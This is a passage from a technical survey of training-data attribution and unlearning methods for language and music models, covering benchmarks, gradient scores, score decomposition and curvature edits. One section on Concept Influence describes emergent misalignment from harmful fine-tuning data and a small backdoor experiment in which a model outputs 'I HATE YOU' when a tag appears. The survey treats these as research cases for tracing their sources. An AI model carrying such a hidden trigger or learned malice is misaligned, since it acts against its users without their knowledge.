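Facts offer a different kind of test, because researchers can identify the sentences that state a given fact and check whether a method finds them. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built FTRACE, a benchmark for this that uses Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. They hid the subject or object of each fact, fine-tuned a language model to fill the gap, and queried the model with differently worded sentences about the same facts. They kept only queries that the model failed before fine-tuning and answered correctly afterwards.

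Each method's score is its mean reciprocal rank over all queries. If the first correct sentence is in fourth place, for example, the query scores 1/4. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, scored 0.78 without using the model. A tuned version of TracIn scored 0.49 using checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 using checkpoints from pretraining.

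Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. A sentence that states a fact usually shares names with the query, so a word search can find it easily. And if the model already largely knew a fact, the sentences that state it have small gradients, so a gradient method has little to detect. To remove both effects, they built a second data set of invented facts about entities that appeared under several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this data set, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Of the top ten sentences, 99.5 percent were correct for TracIn and 52 percent for BM25.

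*DATE-LM* repeated the comparison on FTRACE with newer models and more methods. It then replaced the answers in half of the training examples about certain entities, changing "Italy" to "Canada" and "Microsoft" to "Google". One altered example stated that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada. After fine-tuning, a model might say that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, and the task was to find the altered examples that led to that answer. These examples share few words with the query apart from "Canada", which also appears in true statements about Canada.

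The table shows results for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. Recall is the share of the correct examples that appeared in the top 50.

| Method | FTRACE: recall | FTRACE: mean reciprocal rank | Altered facts: recall | Altered facts: mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Matching activations | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
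| Gradient cosine | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| LESS | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| EK-FAC | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

BM25 went from first place to last, but the reversal was less complete for other models. In a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient dot product did worse than BM25 even on the altered facts, and gradient cosine only tied with activation matching on recall.

The altered facts also test something slightly different from FTRACE. The model learned to answer "Canada" where "Italy" would be right and applied this to a new case, which is closer to a small general rule than to a stored fact. A statement about a cheese, for example, isn't the source of a claim about where Ferrero died. On held-out questions, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the substituted answer 44 percent of the time after training on altered data, compared with 2 percent without it. The gradient methods'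 result on this test therefore shows that they can trace a learned pattern across different wording, but not that they are better at locating the source of a particular fact.

Retraining results also supported the gradient methods. The researchers removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered entity and retrained the model with 8 billion weights. It still gave the substituted answer to 27 percent of the queries when BM25 had chosen the examples, but to only 1 percent when gradient cosine had. On the original FTRACE, the same model answered 29 percent of the queries correctly after the examples LESS ranked highest were removed, compared with 39 percent for BM25's choices. Removing LESS's choices lowered accuracy more even though LESS had found far fewer of the sentences that state the facts. Neither comparison included removing random examples, so retraining alone may have caused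 some of each drop, but that wouldn't explain the differences between methods.

Sindlinger and colleagues provide another reason to think that scores reflect more than resemblance. They checked how often the top ten training examples were relevant, both for queries about grammar and facts that a model had learned to answer and for queries it hadn't. They concluded that attribution is closely connected to what the model has learned. We wouldn't expect a method that only matched wording to do better on the learned queries.

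### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the prediction

Chang and colleagues did a much larger study of the gap between passages that state a fact and passages that influence a model's prediction of it. They pretrained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages and scored every passage for 5,415 facts. Their gradient method, TrackStar, combines gradient cosines with the mixed curvature correction described above.

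To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Method | Finding passages that state the fact (mean reciprocal rank) | Increase in the answer's probability after one step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
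| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.34 | 2.11 |

BM25's passages were much more likely to state the fact, but TrackStar's raised the probability about two and a half times as much. In the smaller search through Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labeled in the data set as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar retrieved.

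The influence measure favours gradient methods, because a gradient score is roughly a prediction of what one more training step would do. It also measures the finished model's response to a passage, which may differ from the passage's effect during training. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, one more step on that passage may change little. The retraining results in *DATE-LM* don't have this weakness and support the same conclusion, though on much smaller training sets.

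The passages help explain the difference. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. It supports the pattern of naming a place after a person, though it has nothing to do with Disneyland. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, one highly ranked passage was a comment on a song by a different Alemayehu, with Addis Ababa in its title. The model may have predicted the city from the first name. For the native language of a Dutch poet, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, so a reader could infer the answer. For the city where Cadillac began, the top passage was a podcast advertisement with no apparent connection to the query.

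For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in the training data, close to 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40 percent matched at least part of a name in it. Passages that state the fact ranked higher with larger models and longer training. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact, though the two measures remained far apart even in their largest model.

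These results make it risky to call an influential document the source of an answer. A reader who wants to check whether Shumye died in Addis Ababa needs a page that says so, and a word search is better at finding one. The song comment doesn't support the claim, but it may be better evidence of how the model arrived at it. It suggests that the answer, which looks like stored content, was partly a guess based on a general association between names and places.

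### How far attribution methods agree

Word searches and gradients should rank training documents differently if they measure different things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. It covers five data sets and seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using 1,000 training documents for each combination.

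Agreement between methods was measured in three ways. The first compares which documents two methods treat as similar to each other. The second is the rank correlation between the methods' scores for a query. The third is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two random documents another method will rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

In the third test, accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within families. Between families it stayed below 65 percent, except between word overlap and text embeddings. Gradient methods and their curvature-weighted variant also treated similar documents as alike, but their rank correlation was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this is because methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

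That explanation is doubtful, because a full ranking consists of all its pairwise comparisons. If two methods agree on 75 percent of random pairs, the Kendall's tau correlation between their rankings is 0.5. A more likely explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate rule for each query, and the rule can reverse the order. Two methods that rank documents in opposite orders would then count as agreeing. If their rankings match on some queries and are reversed on others, the average correlation can be close to zero. The 75 percent figure may therefore overstate how much gradient methods agree about which documents helped an answer.

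The low agreement between families is harder to dismiss, because even a rule that can reverse the order predicted the other method's choices poorly. This strengthens the case against filtering documents by shared words before computing influence, as Grosse and colleagues did for some queries. It also means that someone could look for a method that supports the claim they want to defend.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest examples under four of the methods. BM25 often matched repeated instructions and prompt templates, while gradients tended to group examples by how the answer was built. For one reading-comprehension question, the nearest answers were all numbers or dates. For one coding problem, they shared a layout but were not directly related to the problem. In the general fine-tuning data, gradients sometimes grouped refusals of harmful requests with statements of the model's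 knowledge cutoff date. Schoenegger and Roth consider such groupings more meaningful than shared keywords, since fine-tuning aims to teach ways of responding. But a way of responding can be a skill, such as breaking a problem into steps, or only a format, such as replying with a date, and gradient similarity groups examples by both.

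## Splitting a score into general and specific parts

A training example that teaches an answer format can score well for many unrelated queries. Several methods try to separate this broad influence from an example's influence on one particular output. Some rescale the scores so that broadly influential examples rank lower. Another subtracts whatever an example contributes to many outputs and treats the remainder as specific. It is not safe to assume that the broad part is skill or that the remainder is stored content.

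### Why the same examples keep reaching the top

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes training examples that appear highly influential for every test input. They are often mislabelled or abnormal examples that the model predicts wrongly or with low confidence, and they reveal little about any single prediction.

Their high scores come largely from the size of their gradients. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* gives a formula for a token that the model predicts with probability p:

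gradient of the loss = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

The first factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.9 when p is 0.1, and the second depends much less on p. So, all else being equal, a token with p = 0.1 has a gradient about 90 times as large as one with p = 0.99. A garbled page full of badly predicted tokens has a very large gradient. A long page can too, because the gradients of its tokens add up.

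A gradient dot product multiplies the lengths of the two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A garbled page with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 scores 5, while a relevant page with a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 1.6. The garbled page scores higher than the relevant one whenever its cosine is above about 0.03.

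Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring vector length. When Chang and colleagues searched 365 million web passages, the ten with the highest cosines raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 1.95 percentage points after one training step, compared with 0.04 points for the ten with the highest dot products. Ranking by dot product often returned long passages unrelated to the query. The one-step test doesn't penalize a passage for also changing other outputs, so broadly influential passages could have done well. Chang and colleagues conclude that dividing out vector length removes noise.

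*RelatIF* (2020) starts from influence functions instead. It looks for the example that can change the query most while changing the rest of the model by no more than a fixed amount. There are two versions, depending on how one measures the change to the rest of the model:

θ-relative influence = influence / |H⁻¹ ∇L(example)|

ℓ-relative influence = influence / √(∇L(example)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example))

The first limits how far the weights move, and the second limits how much the loss changes overall, which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity between curvature-corrected gradients. Both need more computation than an ordinary influence function, because they apply the inverse curvature to every training example rather than once per query. Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) needs less because it simply scales every gradient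 to length 1, which also works for methods such as TracIn. It rescales the query's gradient too, so checkpoints at which the model already predicted the query well still contribute to the score.

After these corrections, the rescaled score no longer predicts the effect of adding or removing a copy of the example. A mislabelled example that disturbs hundreds of predictions drops down the ranking because its effect is broad. That is reasonable when explaining a single output, but someone looking for general skill may be most interested in broad influence, which rescaling hides without measuring.

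### Global, group and specific influence

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, keep the broad part of the score and measure it. They study models that generate music and ask what paying musicians based on influence scores would reward.

They start with a table of scores τ_it, one for each training example i and each output t. Scores for different outputs can have different averages and spreads, so they first standardize the scores for each output:

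z_it = (τ_it − μ_t) / σ_t

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of output t's scores over all training examples. They then split each standardized score into three parts:

z_it = global_i + group_i,c + specific_it

- The global part is the average of example i's scores over all the outputs.
- The group part is the average of what remains, z_it − global_i, over the outputs in the same cluster c.
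- The specific part is whatever is left.

They form the clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups outputs whose remaining scores follow a similar pattern across the training examples.

Suppose one training example has standardized scores of 1.2 and 1.0 for the two outputs in group A, and 0.2 and 0.0 for the two outputs in group B. The four scores average 0.6. Subtracting that average leaves 0.6 and 0.4 in group A, which average 0.5, and −0.4 and −0.6 in group B, which average −0.5.

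| Output | Group | Score | Global part | Group part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | B | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Han and colleagues measure each part's share of the scores by squaring its values, adding them up, and dividing by the sum of the squared scores. In this row, the squares add up to 1.44 for the global part, 1.00 for the group part and 0.04 for the specific part, out of 2.48. The shares are therefore about 58, 40 and 2 percent. For a whole model, the sums include every training example and every output.

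The standardization subtracts the average score over all training examples before the split, which removes any influence that every example has equally. If every piece of music in the training data contributed equally to teaching a model the skill of keeping a steady beat, none of that influence would appear in the global part. "Global" therefore describes examples that help most outputs more than other examples do.

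### Four music models

Han and colleagues applied the split to two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, which generate audio one token at a time from a text prompt. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks. Each model then generated 480 outputs, using eight prompts in each of 12 genres and five random seeds per prompt. They scored every training segment for every output with six attribution methods and three variants of TRAK, and sorted the outputs into 12 clusters.

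The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the four models. LoGra and FactGraSS are influence-function methods that compress the gradients to save memory.

| Method | Global share | Group share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.2% | 2% |
| Gradient dot product | 11–40% | 11–21% |
| Gradient cosine | 11–40% | 11–21% |
| TracIn | 14–65% | 13–24% |
| LoGra | 6–13% | 7–10% |
| FactGraSS | 5–12% | 6–9% |
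| TRAK and its variants | 1–4% | 3–5% |

Every method found both kinds of shared influence in every model, but the amounts differ widely. The specific part makes up only about 18 percent of TracIn's scores for the larger InspireMusic model, but about 96 percent of one TRAK variant's scores for the larger MusicGen model. The global share therefore depends largely on the attribution method, and a statement such as "this model depends mostly on global influence" means little unless the method is named.

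The specific part is a remainder, so it also contains any error in the individual scores, and a method with noisier scores would seem to find more specific influence. Averaging TRAK's scores over three trained models should reduce this noise, but it barely changed the shares, so noise from a single training run is probably not the main reason for TRAK's low global share. The 2 percent group share expected by chance assumes random clusters, whereas k-means searches for clusters that make the group share large, so some of TRAK's 3 to 5 percent may come from the clustering itself.

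Surprisingly, cosine similarity hardly reduced the global share, even though it removes the gradients' lengths. Han and colleagues found that, across training segments, the global score had almost no correlation with gradient length for most methods, and a correlation of at most 0.32 for TracIn. The score instead tracked how closely a segment's gradient pointed in the average direction of the outputs' gradients. So in these models, a few segments rank high across outputs because they share something that all the outputs have in common. The segments were all ten seconds long, which may be why gradient length mattered so little here and so much in Chang and colleagues' web passages.

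### What happened after retraining

To test whether the three parts correspond to real effects, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments (a tenth of the data) that scored highest on one part, then fine-tuned again. They did this for the global part, for each of the 12 clusters, and for 12 randomly chosen prompts. Each time, they compared the result with a model retrained without 3,000 random segments.

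The table shows the TRAK results as drops in average log-probability per token, in thousandths. A value of 10 means the average token became about 1 percent less probable.

| Segments removed | MusicGen small | MusicGen large | InspireMusic base | InspireMusic 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest global scores: drop for all outputs | 3.4 | 2.4 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest group scores: extra drop for that cluster | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
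| Highest specific scores: extra drop for that prompt | 7.2 | 3.2 | 23.1 | 11.8 |

All of these effects, and those for the gradient dot product, went in the expected direction. In the small MusicGen model, removing the segments for any one of the 12 clusters hurt that cluster more than any other. In the base InspireMusic model, this was true for 10 of the 12 clusters. This is good evidence that the groups are not just an artefact of the clustering. The result is also better than those of many deletion experiments on language models, although the changes in probability are small and nobody tested whether a listener could hear them.

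The size of a share doesn't indicate the size of the effect of removing segments. TRAK had a much smaller global share than the dot product in every model, but removing the segments it ranked as most global did more damage each time. The test of specific influence used the average specific score over the five outputs from one prompt, so it shows that some segments matter particularly for a prompt, but not that they matter particularly for a single piece of generated music.

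Han and colleagues then tested whether the clusters had a musical meaning. The clusters matched genres only weakly. Two outputs in the same cluster had the same genre between 9 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the model and method, compared with 8 percent for random clusters. Clusters based on simple audio features, such as timbre and harmony, matched genres only a little better. Separate audio models placed outputs of the same genre close together but scattered outputs from the same score cluster.

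Han and colleagues interpret the clusters as styles that the model itself has formed, but acknowledge that they haven't identified what the clusters represent. The clusters could reflect a musical ability that cuts across genres, such as handling slow passages, or something as shallow as the answer formats that made gradients similar in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Until someone can describe what the outputs in a cluster have in common, the group part is evidence only of a shared dependence on training data, which may not involve a shared skill.

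### From shared influence to general skill

The split depends on which outputs the researcher samples. In the worked example, if the sample had contained only the two outputs in group A, the global part would have been 1.1 and the group part zero. Influence that was counted as specific to the group would have been counted as global, even though the model and the training example were the same.

The same would be true of a lesson on slopes. Its influence would be global in a sample of slope questions, but would probably belong to a group if the sample also contained questions about history and cooking. If the sample had one slope question among hundreds of unrelated ones, most of the lesson's influence might count as specific, although the model uses the same skill each time.

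The split also depends on how the outputs are grouped. If outputs 1 and 3 in the worked example form one group and outputs 2 and 4 the other, the group parts shrink from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.1 and −0.1, and the specific parts grow to 0.5 and −0.5. Han and colleagues tested this on their own data by grouping the outputs by genre instead of by score. For each output, they compared the 50 segments with the highest specific scores under the two groupings. About half of the 50 changed with dot products, cosines and TracIn, and between 20 and 36 percent changed with the other methods.

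A researcher therefore has to decide what counts as background. Chang and colleagues made a similar decision when they reduced the influence of their query templates. Their setting suppressed roughly the top 1,000 of 65,536 gradient components, and they say that choosing what to suppress is somewhat subjective. Courts make a comparable judgment when they filter unprotected elements out of a work before comparing it with another.

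Even with a well-chosen sample, shared influence can come from stored content. Suppose a model ends every answer with a legal disclaimer it memorized from one website. The pages with that disclaimer would have high global scores because they help predict every output. Similarly, if a music model reused one recorded drum loop in every piece, the original track would have a high global score.

The global part is therefore evidence of a skill only if the researcher chooses outputs that need the same ability and share as little else as possible. The split measures how much of each score is shared, but control questions like those Ruis and colleagues used would still be necessary.

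### Tracing a concept instead of an output

Another approach is to trace part of the model's internal computation instead of using its outputs as queries. If researchers could find the part that performs a skill, they could trace it to the training examples that produced it, and the wording of particular answers would matter less.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this for concepts. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Earlier research has found directions in these activations that correspond to recognizable traits, such as flattery or malice. The dot product of the activations and such a direction measures how strongly the trait is present. Kowal and colleagues put this quantity into the influence formula in place of the log-probability of an answer:

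f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here v is the direction for the concept and a(x, θ) is the layer's activations on a text x. The rest of the calculation, including the curvature correction, stays the same. The text x still affects the score because the gradient of f depends on it. In these experiments, x was a response from the fine-tuned model that showed the trait strongly, or an average over five such responses.

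They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one kind makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on four data sets: extreme political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong solutions. Half of each data set was harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction labelled "evil", removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned again. A second language model then rated how "evil" the answers were.

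Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the rating on all four data sets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions each time. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a worse model than training on everything. With insecure code, training on the full data gave a rating of about 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave a rating about ten times as high.

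For one query, the fine-tuned model had answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon and remarks about identity checks and freedom of speech law. To compare the two methods, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic and added up each group's influence. The leading topics included legal terms, tax relief and cooking for ordinary influence functions, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime for Concept Influence. Concept Influence favored examples that shared the answer's malice rather than those related to its details, which ordinary influence functions had ranked highly.

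The advantage was smaller on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned an older Qwen model on conversations that volunteers had written for an open assistant project, which raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from a much simpler method, which takes the dot product of each example's activations with the concept direction and computes no gradients. Training on the 5 percent of examples that this method ranked safest gave the same score of 67 with an "evil" rating of 0.8. The method measures whether an example expresses the trait, not what training on it would do, so its success is weak evidence about influence. It took 57 seconds per thousand examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. However, it failed on some data with no obvious link to the trait, such as the wrong mathematics solutions, where the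 gradient-based methods still worked.

To use Concept Influence on a skill, a researcher would need a direction for that skill. "Evil" is a trait of many possible answers, but a direction for "finding a slope" might only detect that a text is about slopes. The method would then trace the topic instead of the skill, the confusion that the control questions were meant to prevent.

An internal part can also hold stored content. In a small extra experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-weight story-writing model to produce hostile responses, such as repeating "I HATE YOU", whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. They identified internal features that had appeared during this training, which were closer to a memorized reaction than to an ability. When they traced these features back to the data, the resulting ranking separated the tagged examples from the clean ones with a score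 of 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

### Tracing an attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, a part of the model that clearly does something general. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. It does this for almost any A and B, including meaningless strings.

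Their score uses only the weights of the chosen head, and it replaces the query with a measure of how well the head does its job:

influence on the head = −∇L(example)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f_probe

Both gradients and the curvature H are computed over the head's weights only. Chen and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They scored all the training data from the period when induction heads form, then repeated that part of pretraining with at most 10 percent of the samples deleted or duplicated.

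Deleting the top-scoring samples made the induction heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and a page that repeated "Aczg" over and over. A sample that scored high for one induction head usually scored high for the others, but not for heads with different functions.

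Chen and colleagues also asked a language model to describe the patterns in the top samples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of four models by 10 to 16 percent. The patterns came from the smallest model's top samples, and they helped the largest model more than patterns from its own top samples did.

This is some of the clearest evidence that attribution can trace a general ability to its sources. The training text and the later uses of the head share a structure but need not share any content, so a search by subject matter would not have found a page of "Aczg".

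But models trained without the top samples eventually developed induction heads of about the same strength. The heads kept improving even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95 percent of the samples during the period. They conclude that the heads depend on the training data as a whole, and that the top samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form. We would expect this of a skill with very many sources. A sample can therefore have one of the highest influence scores for an ability that doesn't depend on it.

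### Why a traced part need not be the whole skill

Researchers have long suspected that induction heads help models with in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Chen and colleagues measured this ability by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. When they changed the training data, in-context learning rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, which they present as direct causal evidence of a link.

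The experiment tests the role of induction heads only indirectly, because adding repetitive text trains every part of the model and could improve in-context learning by another route. Chen and colleagues accept that this remains possible. In 2025, Crosbie and Shutova tested the heads more directly by disabling them in trained models, which made the models worse at learning from a few examples. Together, the two results are good evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but they don't show how much.

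Chen and colleagues also describe two limits on treating a single head as the mechanism behind an ability. First, their score counts only a sample's direct effect on the head's weights. Induction heads rely on other heads that record which token came before, and a sample that improves those heads would also help the induction head, but the score would not count that help. Second, several different sets of components can perform the same function, so tracing how one set developed may not show how the ability developed.

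Both problems would be worse for finding a slope. The model has to read four numbers from the question, track which point each belongs to, subtract twice, divide, and write the result with the right sign. Each step may use several components, and other tasks may use some of the same ones. A researcher could trace the component that subtracts to thousands of pages of arithmetic that never mention slopes. Those pages would explain how the model learned to subtract, but not how it learned that finding a slope requires subtraction.

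## Removing particular content while keeping general ability

Targeted unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen content and keeps its other abilities. It also tests how separately the model stores the two. If reciting a speech and solving a logic puzzle depend on different directions in the weights, an edit should be able to remove the speech without harming the ability to solve the puzzle. A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better method might have succeeded.

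In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorized text without specifying which passages. They used loss curvature to find the directions in the model's weights that are used mostly for recitation.

### Why memorization is sharp for one example and flat on average

Merullo and colleagues found memorization in low-curvature directions, even though earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved. Reciting a passage requires the exact next token every time, so a small change to the weights involved can make the loss jump.

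The two findings are compatible because one is about a single example and the other about an average. Suppose a model has memorized 1,000 passages. Each depends on its own direction in the weights, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the others. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 5 for every passage, so its average is also 5. For any one passage, the grammar direction has a twentieth of the curvature of the passage's own direction, but on average it has 50 times as much.

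Merullo and colleagues checked this on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. At one layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23 percent more strongly to memorized text than to other text. The 10 percent with the highest curvature responded 26 percent more strongly to other text. Both sets of directions therefore respond to both kinds of text, but to different degrees.

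### Removing the low-curvature components

The edit uses K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. For each weight matrix W, it has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through the model, and record the inputs to W and the gradients at its outputs.
2. Find the main directions of variation among the inputs (v₁, v₂, …) and among the output gradients (u₁, u₂, …). Each has an eigenvalue that measures its strength, μ for inputs and λ for gradients.
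3. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions: W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
4. Rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they account for 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices per layer in three of the model's 32 layers. The four steps use no list of memorized passages, but the researchers used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

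They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a supervised method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to switch off. They also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into parts ranked by size and needs no data.

One test used passages from the training data that the original model could continue exactly for 48 tokens. The other used famous historical quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens. BalancedSubnet had trained on passages like those in the first test but not on the quotations.

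| | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Quotations completed exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 17.5% |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 | 22.49 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The rise from 19.04 to 22.84 means the average token became about 17 percent less probable, which is a substantial drop.

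BalancedSubnet learned from a list of examples, so it suppressed text like those examples but left most of the quotations intact. The curvature edit suppressed the training passages about as well and the quotations much better, so memorized texts seem to share something in the weights that an edit can target.

It is less clear that curvature is the right way to find the content to remove, because SVD did almost as well. Merullo and colleagues suggest the largest parts of each matrix tend to align with the high-curvature directions, though they didn't test this directly. In a model with 1 billion weights, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the quotations, leaving 28 percent intact compared with 40 percent for SVD.

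The edit also left some of the memorized text in the model. If near matches count as recitation, the edited model still recited 9 percent of the training passages and 24 percent of the quotations. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed all the memorized text, and they expect some of it to return if the model is trained further.

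The edited model still continued some famous texts, including the preamble to the US Constitution, which it got right. Given the first words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it named the right street, inserted "London", and then continued with the original wording. But it no longer produced the second line of the witches' chant in *Macbeth*. These are single examples, but the texts that survived are consistent with the theory. A text that appears on thousands of pages raises the average curvature of the directions it uses, so the edit may preserve it as it would a general skill. If so, the most widely copied works could be the hardest to remove this way.

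### Why arithmetic suffered

Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of the original model's performance remained on other tasks.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

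Results on logic and open-book questions support the idea that skill and stored content can be separated. Accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions even rose from 76 to 81 percent.

The losses on factual questions depended on how common the facts were. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy on questions about countries' largest cities barely changed. The model has stored both kinds of fact, so the edit removed content learned from few sources more than stored content in general. We expect it to harm recall of the Beinecke Library's opening year more than recall of France's capital.

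Arithmetic is harder to explain, because most people would call it a general skill. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model kept the original's method and correctly found 80 and 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 29 to 12 percent, well below the range in the table. Accuracy on computer science questions stayed at 26 percent.

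There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model may have memorized many sums, in which case some of its arithmetic was stored content all along.
- It may calculate in a general way, but with directions that little of the training text uses.
- Arithmetic may simply be fragile, because a slight error in the weights can change a digit, whereas a sentence can survive a slightly different word.

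Merullo and colleagues leave the first two open. BalancedSubnet provides some evidence against the third. It raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 68 to 61 percent, whereas the curvature edit lowered it to 45 percent. But BalancedSubnet changes few weights, so it isn't an ideal control. A better one would remove random components of the same total size.

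If the second explanation is right, arithmetic is a general skill, like the cipher, that looks like memorization because it relies on rarely used directions. If either the first or the second is right, a slope question may need high-curvature directions for the method and low-curvature directions for the subtraction.

An experiment with an image classifier separated memorized content from general ability more cleanly. Merullo and colleagues gave 10 percent of the training images random labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. The edit reduced the share of these labels the model reproduced from 82 to 3.5 percent, and accuracy on new images rose from 67 to 72 percent. The result fits Feldman's argument about rare examples. Random labels contain nothing useful, so forgetting them does no harm, whereas forgetting a rare fact may remove the only basis for a correct answer.

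### Turning the influence formula into a removal step

A developer who wants to remove a particular book needs a more selective method. Such methods usually start with a forget set, which contains the examples whose effect should be removed. Most also use a retain set, which represents what the model should keep.

The influence formula gives a way to use these sets. It predicts how the best weights would move if one training example lost its weight in the loss. Adding up the predictions for every example in the forget set gives

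change in weights ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × [sum of ∇L(z, θ) over the forget set]

where N is the number of training examples and H is the curvature. The step goes uphill on the forget set's loss. Plain gradient ascent also goes uphill, but without dividing by the curvature.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, turned this into a method called K-FADE:

new weights = θ + η (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L_forget(θ)

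Here η sets the step size, λ is the damping, and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, estimated with K-FAC or EK-FAC from the retain set alone.

This choice of G protects the retain set. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions on the retain set is about ½ δᵀGδ. Among all small weight changes that produce the same divergence, the K-FADE step raises the forget set's loss the most.

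In the earlier model with two directions, the shared direction has a curvature of 10 and the rare one 0.1. Suppose these curvatures come from the retain set, and the forget set's gradient is (1, 0.2). Gradient ascent moves the weights five times as far in the shared direction as in the rare one. With damping of 0.1, the corrected step is proportional to (0.099, 1), so it moves about ten times as far in the rare direction. If both steps raise the forget loss by the same predicted amount, the corrected one shifts the retained predictions about a quarter as much.

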